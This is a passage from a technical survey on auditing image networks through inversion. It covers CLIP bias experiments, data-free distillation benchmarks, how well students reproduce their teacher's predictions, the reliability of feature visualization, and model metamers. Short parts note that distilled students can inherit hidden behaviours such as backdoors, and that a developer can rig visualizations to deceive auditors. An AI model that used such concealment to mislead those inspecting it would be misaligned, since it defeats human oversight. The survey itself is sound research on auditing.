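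To invert CLIP for a prompt $p$, Kazemi and colleagues start from noise and search for the image whose embedding is closest to that of the prompt:

$$\max_x\; \cos\big(V(A(x)),\, T(p)\big) + \mathrm{Reg}(x)$$

$A$ is a random change of position, size or colour at each step, and $\mathrm{Reg}$ is an image prior that includes total variation. They made 100 images per prompt from different starting noise and had a second CLIP model classify each as showing a man or a woman. It classified 98 of the images for "a successful student in university" as men. It classified every nurse, kindergarten teacher and midwife as a woman, but only one of the firefighters, one of the construction workers and three of the mechanics. When the prompt specified the gender, nearly every image matched it.

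Some images were also sexually explicit. The safety checker from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flagged as unsafe some images produced from prompts as innocuous as a beautiful landscape, a map of Africa or a scientist at work. It also flagged images produced from the names of celebrities, especially women, including 94 out of 100 images for one actress.

These images are a skewed sample of nurses, since some nurses are men. Kazemi and colleagues read the skew as evidence about CLIP and its training data, but the method used to make the images could also have contributed. Yin and colleagues faced a similar question about DeepInversion, whose images tend to have similar colours and plain backgrounds. They left open whether the classifier retains only what it needs to tell classes apart or the images resemble each other because they all start from the same kind of noise.

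One way to separate them is to keep the method and change the network. Kazemi and colleagues repeated the celebrity test on three CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. OpenAI has not disclosed its model's training data. The other two models were trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, public collections of about 400 million and two billion captioned images. The following shares of flagged images pool the counts for five female and four male celebrities.

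| Training data | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's undisclosed data | 66% | 14% |
| LAION-400M | 37% | 11% |
| LAION-2B | 17% | 11% |

The models' training evidently matters, since the method was the same each time and so cannot account for the fall from 66% to 17%. Image quality is also an unlikely explanation. Kazemi and colleagues found that models trained on small datasets give poor inversions, but LAION-2B, the larger of the two public collections, yielded the fewest flagged images of women. The rates for men hardly change and may partly reflect a background level of false alarms.

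The landscape prompt is weaker evidence. Kazemi and colleagues found that the words with embeddings closest to the prompt were "scenic", "mountains" and similar words, so CLIP's text encoder does not place landscapes near obscenity. But the words closest to the synthesized image were mostly obscene insults. The search found an unusual image that CLIP matches to both the prompt and obscene words, and real photographs of landscapes may have embeddings far from that image's.

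The gender counts have a different weakness, because maximization exaggerates small preferences. Suppose the best image of a male student has a similarity of 0.41 to the prompt and the best image of a female student 0.40. A search that usually finds the best image will return men nearly every time, although CLIP barely distinguishes the two. The count of 98 therefore shows the direction of a preference but very little about its size. It also may not reflect a stereotype about success, since the prompts for a low-paying job, a high-paying job and a criminal all produced 96 or 97 men, which looks more like a general default to men.

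The judges are not independent of CLIP. One is a second CLIP model, and the Stable Diffusion checker relies on a CLIP image encoder. The second CLIP model may have learned the same associations as the first, and it had to label even ambiguous figures as "man" or "woman", so it could have labelled an unclear figure in a hospital as a woman because of the hospital. Its success on prompts such as "a male nurse" shows that it can recognize a clear man in that setting, but not how it labels unclear figures.

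A better test would use matched real images. An auditor could collect pairs of photographs of students, one of a man and one of a woman, with similar poses, clothes and backgrounds, and compute the average difference in their similarity to the neutral prompt:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\cos\big(V(x_i^{\text{man}}), T(p)\big) - \cos\big(V(x_i^{\text{woman}}), T(p)\big)\Big]$$

If the man's photograph scored higher in 95 of 100 pairs, the inversion would have revealed a real property of the network that would affect anyone using CLIP to search or rank photographs, but if it scored higher in only 52, the method would have magnified a negligible difference. The auditor could test the landscape prompt by mixing real landscapes with explicit photographs and checking which CLIP ranks first. It would also be useful to keep the same network and change the method, for example by using a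 different prior or starting image.

Kazemi and colleagues ran one check on a real photograph, a portrait of the actress with 94 flagged images. Several of the 200 words closest to it were sexual. But they did not compare it with a matched photograph of anyone else, and their word list made this result more likely. About 1,900 of its 11,913 words came from lists of obscenities and body parts, so 200 words drawn at random would include around 30 of them. Kazemi and colleagues caution that what they found need not appear when CLIP is used normally.

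Kazemi and colleagues also found that the prompt "a big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, which suggests that CLIP registers the words of a caption but not how they relate. This observation has better support than the previous one, because an earlier experiment they cite, by Yamada, Tang and Yildirim, found the same weakness without inversion. Given a picture of a yellow lemon beside a purple eggplant and asked for the colour of the lemon, CLIP chose purple.

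## How much of a network's knowledge does data-free distillation recover?

A data-free student starts with random weights and is trained only on synthesized inputs and the teacher's outputs on them. If it then classifies real photographs well, the knowledge it needed must have come from those inputs and outputs.

Data-free distillation provides cleaner evidence in one respect than distillation on real data, where the student usually also gets the correct labels and can learn from them without the teacher. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 networks to find out how much the teacher contributes. As a control, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information about the teacher. Students trained this way often improved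 more than students with a real teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as support for the view that distillation often helps by keeping a student from fitting its labels too closely. This effect cannot explain the success of a data-free student, which has no correct labels to fit.

A failure is harder to interpret. The inputs may have lacked the knowledge, or the training may have failed to extract it.

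### The DeepInversion results

Yin and colleagues tested DeepInversion on CIFAR-10 by adding the terms of its objective one at a time. At each step, they trained new students on the synthesized images and measured the students' accuracy on real photographs. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Terms used to make the images | VGG-11 teacher, VGG-11 student | VGG-11 teacher, ResNet-18 student | ResNet-34 teacher, ResNet-18 student |
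|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| + image prior | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| + stored feature statistics | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
| + student disagreement | 90.78% | 90.36% | 93.26% |
| *Teacher's accuracy* | *92.34%* | *92.34%* | *95.42%* |

Images synthesized using only the classification loss are noise, although the teacher assigns them to the intended classes. Students trained on them barely beat guessing. So a set of inputs can include every class, according to the teacher's labels, and still capture almost nothing of how the teacher handles photographs. Adding the image prior makes the pixels smoother, which helps somewhat.

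The stored feature statistics contributed most, adding 61 points with the ResNet-34 teacher. Most of the recovery therefore depended on these statistics, which summarize the real training images and remain in the weights.

The disagreement term added about two points with the ResNet-34 teacher and more than six with the VGG-11 teacher, which suggests that the earlier images left out regions where the student was still wrong. This procedure also adds a new batch of images every 50 training steps, so some of the gain may come from having more images.

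Yin and colleagues then turned to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images. The teacher was a ResNet-50 with 77.26% accuracy, and the student had the same architecture.

| Training images | Number | Passes | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 90 | 76.1% |
| Photographs from MS COCO, another dataset | 127,000 | 90 | 72.3% |
| Images from BigGAN, a generator | 215,000 | 90 | 64.0% |
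| DeepInversion images | 140,000 | 90 | 68.0% |
| DeepInversion images, with mixup | 140,000 | 250 | 73.8% |

The best data-free student came within 3.5 points of its teacher, but it trained for longer than the others and used mixup, which blends pairs of images. After 90 passes, a student trained on synthesized images scored about eight points lower than one trained on ImageNet photographs, though it also had fewer images. Training on photographs from MS COCO, a different collection, worked better than training on DeepInversion images. Someone who has ordinary photographs might therefore get more out of a teacher by using those.

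Yin and colleagues also used synthesized images to repair a network after pruning, which removes some of its filters. When they removed half the filters of a ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 1.9%. Retraining restored it to 69.8% with ImageNet photographs and 60.7% with images from Adaptive DeepInversion. With a fifth of the filters removed, retraining brought accuracy to 74.9% and 73.3%, respectively. The synthesized images came closer to working as well as photographs when the pruned network had retained more of its knowledge.

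### Large datasets

Data-free distillation now works about as well as training on real data for small images, at least with favorable architectures. In *Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a ResNet-18 trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs reached 95.20% accuracy. Students distilled from a ResNet-34 with two data-free methods, NAYER and UniDFKD, reached 95.21% and 95.33%.

The full ImageNet is still much harder. *PRISM* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on subsets of ImageNet and on the full dataset, distilling a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18. Three use inversion, and the other three get their images from a diffusion model, an image generator trained on outside data.

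| Method | Images from | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMI | Inversion | 91.7% | 68.4% | 37.2% |
| Fast | Inversion | 93.3% | 74.8% | 39.5% |
| NAYER | Inversion | 92.8% | 72.1% | 38.6% |
| DM-KD | Diffusion model | 93.7% | 77.6% | 53.6% |
| GenQ | Diffusion model | 94.2% | 80.1% | 55.9% |
| PRISM | Diffusion model | 94.7% | 83.5% | 65.1% |
| *Real photographs* | | *92.5%* | *83.4%* | *69.7%* |

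Part of the drop at 1,000 classes comes from having fewer synthesized images per class. Each method produced 1,000 images per class for the 10-class subset and 1,300 for the 100-class subset, but only 140 for the full dataset. The student in the bottom row had about 1,300 photographs per class. But the inversion methods were already far behind at 100 classes, where they had as many images as the real set.

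Tran, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for ImageNet via Multi-Resolution Data Generation*, attribute the problem to resolution. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values, and a generator fills many of them with noise when it has no real pictures to guide it. Their method, MUSE, produces smaller images and concentrates the evidence for the class near the centre. They also note that DeepInversion needed more than 3,000 GPU-hours on ImageNet, and that its faster successors do not train competitive students from scratch. This may be why the inversion scores in the table are so far below the 73.8% from 2020, although that experiment also used larger networks.

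The diffusion-based methods do better, but their images no longer come from the teacher alone. PRISM uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to write varied prompts for each class, and Stable Diffusion turns them into images. The teacher guides the later stages of this process and supplies the outputs that the student learns from. The student's 65.1% therefore measures how much the teacher's outputs on suitable images can convey, but it does not show that those images could have been recovered from the teacher.

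An outside generator also has its own skews. For the ImageNet class "papillon", a small spaniel whose name is French for butterfly, DM-KD produced butterflies. PRISM avoids this by adding definitions to its prompts, which also specify styles such as oil painting and cartoon. When He and colleagues tested on ImageNet-R, a collection of unusual renderings of ImageNet objects, PRISM's student scored 21.2%, slightly above the 20.4% of the student trained on real photographs. This helps someone who wants a good student but complicates an audit, because some of the student's ability may reflect Stable Diffusion's knowledge of cartoons.

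### Teachers without batch normalization

Many modern image classifiers, including vision transformers, use layer normalization, which stores no running statistics for DeepInversion's most useful term to match. The UniDFKD experiments by He and colleagues show the effect of this on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Architecture of teacher and student | Best earlier method | UniDFKD | Real photographs |
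|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (batch normalization) | 78.60% | 83.08% | 84.72% |
| ConvNeXt | 39.50% | 83.40% | 86.27% |
| ViT | 39.30% | 71.16% | 83.20% |
| Swin | 29.76% | 71.00% | 88.30% |

UniDFKD came from an investigation into why the stored statistics help. He and colleagues matched the statistics of one part of the network at a time and found that matching only the deepest part worked nearly as well as matching every part. Activations there reflect the class of an image more than its texture. They concluded that the statistics mainly supply information about meaning, and that other sources could provide it.

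Their main source is text. DeepSeek-V4 writes 200 captions for each class from the class name alone, and a CLIP text encoder converts them into embeddings that guide every layer of the generator. UniDFKD also assumes that objects usually appear near the centre of a photograph, and trains the student to rely on the same image regions as the teacher. The process uses no real images directly, but CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, so it brings in outside knowledge about what things look like. NAYER and MUSE use text embeddings of the class names in a similar way.

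On CIFAR-10, UniDFKD depends little on captions and text embeddings. A ViT student reached 93.91% accuracy with the full method and 92.69% without them, compared with 94.01% for a student trained on real photographs. The captions may matter more on ImageNet-100, where the generator has to distinguish ten times as many classes.

### Access to outputs only

All the methods described so far use the teacher's weights. *ZOPGA-KD* uses only its output scores, but estimating gradients from them takes many queries. A ResNet-18 student reached 87.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40,000 synthesized images and about 44 million queries, and 91.32% with 200,000 images and about 200 million queries. So many queries may be practical for a small classifier running locally, but hardly for a commercial service that charges by the query.

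Some services return only the top-1 label, the name of the most likely class. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a method called DIP-KD. The method mixes random noise at several scales, from single pixels to large patches of colour, then distorts the resulting images and joins pieces of them along irregular outlines. It trains a first student on the teacher's labels for these images, then uses this student to make the images more distinct from each other and to provide the probabilities that the teacher does not return.

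| Dataset | Teacher | DIP-KD student |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.21% | 83.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.36% | 52.85% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.08% | 28.03% |
| Blood cells | 98.19% | 73.98% |

Distillation from top-1 labels recovers much of the teacher's accuracy on ten everyday classes, but less than half of it on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. An earlier method, DFHL-RS, did slightly better on Tiny-ImageNet, with 30.52% accuracy.

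DIP-KD creates its starting images without using the teacher. On CIFAR-10, replacing uniform noise with multi-scale noise raised the student's accuracy from 14% to 73%. This limits what we can conclude about synthesized inputs from a student's high accuracy, because the knowledge can come largely from the teacher's outputs, and the inputs only have to be varied enough to elicit them.

### Diversity

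In the PRISM study, He and colleagues measured how well three methods covered ImageNet-100. They report precision (roughly the share of synthesized images that resemble real ones) and recall (roughly the share of real images the synthesized set represents).

| Method | Precision | Recall | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAYER | 96.7% | 51.2% | 72.1% |
| GenQ | 73.5% | 60.8% | 80.1% |
| PRISM | 81.6% | 66.0% | 83.5% |

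Student accuracy rose with recall, and the method with the highest precision produced the worst student. Three methods are too few to establish a rule, especially since they differ in other ways. But useless inputs can have high precision. When Vo and colleagues compared uniform noise with CIFAR-10 photographs, the noise had 100% precision and zero recall.

DIP-KD is a more direct test because one of its steps exists only to increase diversity. That step raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by about three points and more than doubled a strict measure of coverage, the share of real photographs with a synthesized image in their immediate neighbourhood, measured by the teacher's internal features. Coverage was still only 14.66%, yet the final student classified 83% of real photographs correctly.

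A student can evidently generalize across large gaps in its training inputs, but an audit gives no result for a region where it has no probes, even if a student trained on the same probes would do well there. Good distillation results therefore do not show that a set of inputs covers enough to serve as a test.

### Why generators drift

In adversarial methods, the generator is trained to produce inputs on which the student and teacher disagree, so its outputs change as the student learns. Suppose the student misclassifies striped textures. The generator produces stripes until the student matches the teacher on them, then shifts to something else, such as blotches. The student now trains mostly on blotches, which can undo what it learned about stripes. Data-free distillation lacks the fixed reference that real images give the discriminator in an ordinary generative adversarial network.

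*Momentum Adversarial Distillation* (Do, Le et al., 2022) suggests why this gets worse with more classes. If the teacher is certain that an image belongs to one class, the generator can create disagreement by making the student choose any of the others. With 1,000 classes there are 999 ways to do this, and the generator may jump between them from one update to the next.

One response is to keep old images and continue training on them. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data* (2021) does this with a memory of past samples, which takes up storage and slows training. Do and colleagues instead keep a second generator whose weights $\tilde\theta$ are a running average of the first generator's weights $\theta$:

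$$\tilde{\theta}_t = \alpha\, \tilde{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, \theta_t$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, each update moves the second generator a twentieth of the way towards the first. The student trains on images from both, so it keeps seeing images similar to those it learned from earlier. Do and colleagues also assign a class to each image before generating it, which stops the generator from jumping between classes and keeps the classes balanced.

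On CIFAR-100, the method's ResNet-18 student reached 77.31% accuracy, slightly more than the 77.10% of a student trained on real photographs. With a smaller pair of networks, the student reached 64.05%, compared with 73.56% when trained on real photographs. Recovery with the same method and dataset can thus range from nearly complete to much lower, depending on the pair of networks.

Diversity can also destabilize training. Lyu and colleagues found that mixing frequency patterns between classes made the generator's images more varied, but their quality then fluctuated. They attribute this partly to a conflict between diversity, which favours spread-out predictions, and knowledge transfer, which favours confident ones. To counter this, they have the generator and the student share an additional task of reconstructing missing frequencies.

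According to *Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay* (2022), a student trained only on new samples often fluctuates in accuracy and gets worse over time, so its score depends on when training stops. *ZOPGA-KD* tests its student on real images after every pass and reports the best result, which it describes as standard practice. People without real images cannot choose the best moment this way, so they should expect a somewhat worse student than the published accuracy suggests.

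### Accuracy and fidelity

The accuracies above are averages over all classes, so a small average loss can hide a large loss on a few of them. DeepInversion's best ImageNet student scored 3.46 points below its teacher. It could have been slightly worse on every class, or it could have matched the teacher on 955 classes and failed completely on the other 45.

Uneven losses occur in practice when inputs are unbalanced. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* trained students on a fixed number of real CIFAR-10 photographs from some of the ten classes, and accuracy rose steadily as more classes were included. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) found a trade-off between average and worst-class accuracy, even with real data. Because synthesized images are unbalanced across classes, a data-free student's average accuracy is weak evidence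 of its accuracy on any particular class.

A student can also match its teacher's accuracy while giving different answers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a student's accuracy from its fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the teacher's predictions. A simple measure of fidelity is the share of inputs on which both choose the same class.

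The accuracies of a teacher and its student only loosely limit how often the two disagree. In the DeepInversion experiment on CIFAR-10, the teacher was wrong on 4.58% of photographs and the best student on 6.74%. They would disagree on 2.16% of photographs if the student repeated all of the teacher's errors exactly, and on 11.32% if they never erred on the same photograph. For the best ImageNet student, the range is 3.46% to 48.94%.

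Stanton and colleagues measured fidelity on CIFAR-100 using a student with the same architecture as its teacher, so the student could in principle have copied the teacher exactly. Yet the two networks agreed on fewer than 80% of test photographs, even when the researchers added 50,000 generated images to the real training set. In a similar experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images themselves was 79% after 300 passes and 83% after 5,000. The student matched the teacher almost perfectly only when its weights started partway to the teacher's. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the difficulty of the optimization and that the choice of images mattered less.

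These students were trained on real photographs. Data-free students face the same optimization problem with worse inputs, so they are unlikely to agree with their teachers more generally. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that agreement always falls short of 100%, though it tends to be higher where distillation helps more. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that in language models, agreement with the teacher is only weakly related to how well the student performs.

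The disagreements matter because an audit is often about the teacher's errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared distilled students with networks trained without the teacher. When distillation clearly made a student more like its teacher, agreement usually rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. This may be partly a ceiling effect, since independently trained networks already agree on most easily classified inputs. Even so, students can inherit mistakes, and possibly hidden behaviours such as backdoors, that comparing average accuracies would not reveal.

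High agreement needs a control too, because two accurate networks will often agree even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student in the same way from an independent teacher, and found that it often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first student did. An auditor could run the same comparison with data-free students on a sample of real inputs. If the first student agrees with the first teacher no more than the second student does, the first student has learned how to do the task from the synthesized inputs, but little that is specific to the network under audit.

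## Do inputs built by inversion show how a network handles real ones?

A data-free student only needs to learn the right answers, and it can learn many of them from images that don't resemble anything real. Studying a network through inversion requires more. Suppose an auditor synthesizes an image for the class "cat", sees whiskers and paws, and reports that the network recognizes cats by them. The report is right only if the network handles the synthesized image much as it handles a photograph of a cat. *Feature Visualization* assumes something like this when it recommends optimization for separating what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside it.

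### Comparing activations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the assumption on Inception-V1, an image classifier common in research on feature visualization. They reasoned that a good visualization of a class should activate roughly the same units, layer by layer, as photographs of that class. To compare two images at a layer, they computed the Spearman correlation of the activations, which is high when both images rank the layer's units in a similar order from least to most active. They then put the result on a scale set by real photographs:

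$$\text{score}_l = \frac{s_l^{\text{vis}} - s_l^{\text{diff}}}{s_l^{\text{same}} - s_l^{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $s_l^{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation at layer $l$ between visualizations and photographs of the same class, $s_l^{\text{same}}$ is the average for two photographs of one class, and $s_l^{\text{diff}}$ is the average for photographs of different classes. The score is 1 when a visualization is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other, and 0 when it is only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are. For example, if the three correlations were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the score would be 0.1.

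A full comparison of all 1,000 classes at every layer would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues drew ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. For about the first two thirds of the network's layers, the scores were close to 0, meaning that the activations for a cat visualization were no more similar to those for cat photographs than to those for photographs of pizzas or airplanes. The scores rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

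Some rise near the end is expected, because the optimization pushes up the score of the chosen class, which the layers just before the output determine. Differences in the earliest layers might also be harmless, since they could come from grain or colour. Differences in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because *Feature Visualization* reports that these layers respond to textures and parts of objects, the features an auditor hopes to see in the picture.

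Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether any unfamiliar image would have scored as badly. They recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection on which classifiers lose 10–15% of their accuracy, and from NINCO, which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same kind of object still produced more similar activations than visualizations and ImageNet photographs did, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not explain the low scores, though visualizations may be more unfamiliar than the NINCO photographs.

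Making synthetic images look realistic may not solve the problem either. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) used Stable Diffusion to generate images similar in content to real test images. These also produced different activations in a classifier's hidden layers than the real images did, and loss of image quality did not fully explain the difference.

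The scores cover only last-layer units in one network, visualized with one method, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks may give different results. Even a visualization with a high score could mislead an auditor. They give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always showed cows on grass. A lifelike visualization of cows on grass would activate the same units as the photographs and pass the check, but an auditor might still conclude that the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues also demonstrated that a developer can make a network's visualizations show arbitrary patterns while its behaviour on real images stays essentially the same, so a developer could deceive an auditor deliberately.

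### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

Better optimization would not remove all of these problems. Geirhos and colleagues proved a theorem about the case where visualization finds the exact inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses. The auditor must use these two inputs and their responses to predict how the unit responds to a new input.

A one-dimensional case is enough to see the difficulty. Suppose that an image is a single grey patch with brightness $x$, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and that two units respond to it as follows:

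$$f_A(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2x - 1 & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 1 & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

Both units respond with 0 to black and with 1 to white, so the auditor can get the same two pictures for both. But at medium grey, where $x = \tfrac12$, unit A does not respond at all and unit B responds fully. Whatever the auditor predicts for medium grey will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units. Someone who ignored the pictures and always guessed 0.5 would never do worse than that. (Unit B also reaches its maximum at lower brightnesses, but giving the flat parts a slight upward slope would remove the ties and change the responses very little.)

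The theorem generalizes this. For any unit, and any rule that predicts its responses from its highest and lowest points, some other function has the same highest and lowest points, but the rule's prediction for it is wrong at some input by at least half the function's range. This holds for the functions that neural networks compute, and also when the auditor knows that the response only rises or only falls, or that it consists of straight pieces. In all these cases, the auditor can't be sure whether the response to a new input is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

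Prediction becomes possible only under much tighter restrictions. Both units in the example have stretches where the response climbs at a rate of 2. An auditor who knew that the response never changes faster than a rate of 1 could rule out both, because only the straight line $f(x) = x$ gets from 0 to 1 that slowly. But for an image with two pixels, even knowing that the response is linear may not be enough. The functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both reach their minimum of 0 at $(0, 1)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1, 0)$, yet at $(1, 1)$ the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Real pictures have many thousands of pixels, and the response of a unit deep in a network is far from linear in them.

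This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often trained networks contain units that would mislead an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they point out that the counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily produce.

They also argue that the theorem extends to the real photographs that activate a unit most strongly, since these are peaks too. Real data therefore helps less if the auditor looks only at those photographs. An auditor who also looks at photographs that activate the unit weakly or moderately learns about the rest of the function, which the peaks don't determine.

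The theorem suggests that units with simpler responses should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues found some preliminary support for this. They used 84 units of Inception-V1 for which an earlier study had measured how well people could predict the response. For each unit, they measured how sharply the optimization path turned on its way from a real photograph to a visualization. People were better at predicting the responses of units whose paths started out straighter, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. But interpretability showed no relationship to the distance of the whole path from a straight line.

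### How well people predict a unit's response

Whether visualizations are useful in practice depends partly on the people using them, which experiments can test. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images that activated a channel of Inception-V1 very strongly or very weakly, then asked them to choose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were feature visualizations in some trials and, as a simple baseline, ImageNet photographs in others.

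Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic reference images and in 92 ± 2% with photographs. Guessing would have given 50%, and participants who saw no reference images scored close to that. Participants were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, participants who saw only one reference image scored 65 ± 5% if it was synthetic and 73 ± 4% if it was a photograph. People familiar with image networks did no better than others. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than channels picked at random.

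Feature visualizations contain information about how a network responds to photographs, but people made more than twice as many errors with them as with photographs. Both results probably overstate how well an auditor would do. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best achievable performance, so each trial used one photograph with very high activation and one with very low activation. Most images a network receives in use fall between these extremes.

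The 92% also depended on having many photographs to choose from. The researchers chose both the reference images and the test photographs from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. An auditor with twenty real images may have none that strongly activates a given channel. Synthesized images may then be the best evidence available, and combining them with the few real ones is better than relying on either alone.

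Geirhos and colleagues explain that people can guess a particular unit's responses correctly without contradicting the theorem. People assume that a unit whose visualization shows feathers will respond to photographs of feathers, and this is apparently right for many units in trained networks. But for each such unit, one can construct another with the same visualization for which the assumption fails. An auditor has no established way to tell from the visualization which kind of unit produced it.

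Instead of maximizing activations, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. This discourages patterns that repeat across the whole picture, because they produce too many high activations to match that distribution. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit under study, to keep out backgrounds such as the grass behind a bird. In a user study, people found the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods.

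This improvement requires real images, either a random selection from a class or the patches of training images that a unit responds to most, whereas DeepInversion needs none. An auditor who has suitable reference images can also feed them to the network directly. The synthesized picture adds a summary of what the network detects in them. Its realistic look is weak evidence that the network requires realistic inputs, because the method imposed that look by matching real images.

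### Metamers

Another way to find out what a network registers is to look for inputs it cannot distinguish. In perception research, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. A model metamer is an input that a network represents in nearly the same way as a given real input.

To make one, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, first run a photograph or sound recording $x$ through a network and record the activations $a_l(x)$ at a chosen layer. They then start from random noise and adjust it by gradient descent until its activations match:

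$$\min_{x'}\; \frac{\big\| a_l(x') - a_l(x) \big\|_2}{\big\| a_l(x) \big\|_2}$$

A synthesized input qualified as a metamer only if its activations matched the original's much better than those of randomly paired inputs matched each other, and if the network assigned it to the same class as the original. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so two inputs that match at one layer also match at all later layers, though they may differ at earlier ones.

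Metamers exist because a network discards information. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, count the independent directions in which a small change to an input has almost no effect on a layer's activations. If the input has $d$ values, and small changes can move the activations in only $r$ independent directions, there are $d - r$ such directions. For an ImageNet picture with 150,000 values and a final layer with 1,000 class scores, there are at least 149,000.

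Much of this is desirable, because a good classifier needs many invariances, which are changes to the input that leave its response the same. For example, it should still recognize a cat when the cat turns its head or the light changes. The network's invariances may or may not match people's. If they do, a person will still see a cat in a metamer of a cat photograph, even if the pose or light is different.

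Feather and colleagues tested ten image classifiers by asking people to sort metamers into 16 categories. People recognized the metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photographs. They recognized fewer from later layers and performed close to chance on those from the last layers, many of which look like noise. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. People could also rarely identify the word in late-layer metamers from two networks trained to recognize speech. The effect also appeared in networks trained without labels and in networks trained to rely less on texture.

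Like people, other networks generally failed to recognize the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, which is evidence against networks sharing a way of seeing that people lack. Across 219 layers of various image networks, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the ones that people recognized. Feather and colleagues concluded that many of the invariances are specific to a single network and go beyond what the task requires. Yin and colleagues similarly found that other classifiers seldom recognized their DeepDream images.

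A photograph of a dog and a metamer that looks like noise may produce nearly the same activations in a late layer, so an auditor who inverts that layer cannot tell from the activations which one the network received. Which image the search returns depends on the starting noise and the prior, and only a search without a prior shows how much the network ignores. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, a prior that favours smooth images made metamers easier for people to recognize, but still much harder than photographs.

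Metamers also show that the activation check is inadequate if it covers only late layers. A late-layer metamer of a cat photograph would score about as well as a photograph at that layer and every later one, even if it looked like static. Many quality measures compare only final features, so an auditor who did the same would miss the difference. A synthesized input therefore needs to match in the earlier layers too.

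Excessive invariance occurs in graph neural networks as well as in networks that process pictures and sounds. Graph neural networks process items and the links between them, such as papers and citations. Xu and colleagues changed an item's features or links considerably without changing the network's internal representation. Adjusting the architecture and training reduced the effect only partly.

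By contrast, exact metamers do not arise in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts lead to different internal states. They found no two texts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm recovered the exact input text from the activations. A complete internal state therefore identifies a single text, unlike a written answer. However, two different states can be extremely close, and the model may then respond to both texts in the same way.

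### Better training and better searches

Adversarial training can reduce the mismatch between networks and people. It adds small perturbations to the training images, chosen to make the network err, and teaches the network to classify the images correctly anyway. Feather and colleagues found that it made metamers considerably easier to recognize, both for people and for other networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not help. People still did not recognize all metamers from the late layers of the adversarially trained networks. Among 25 such networks, robustness was not significantly correlated with how recognizable the metamers were.

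This advice is useful to developers who want networks that others can inspect. It helps auditors less, because they have to examine the network as it is, and clearer metamers from a retrained network would not describe the original. An auditor with access to several networks can instead search for inputs that match in all of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that this makes late-layer metamers more recognizable.

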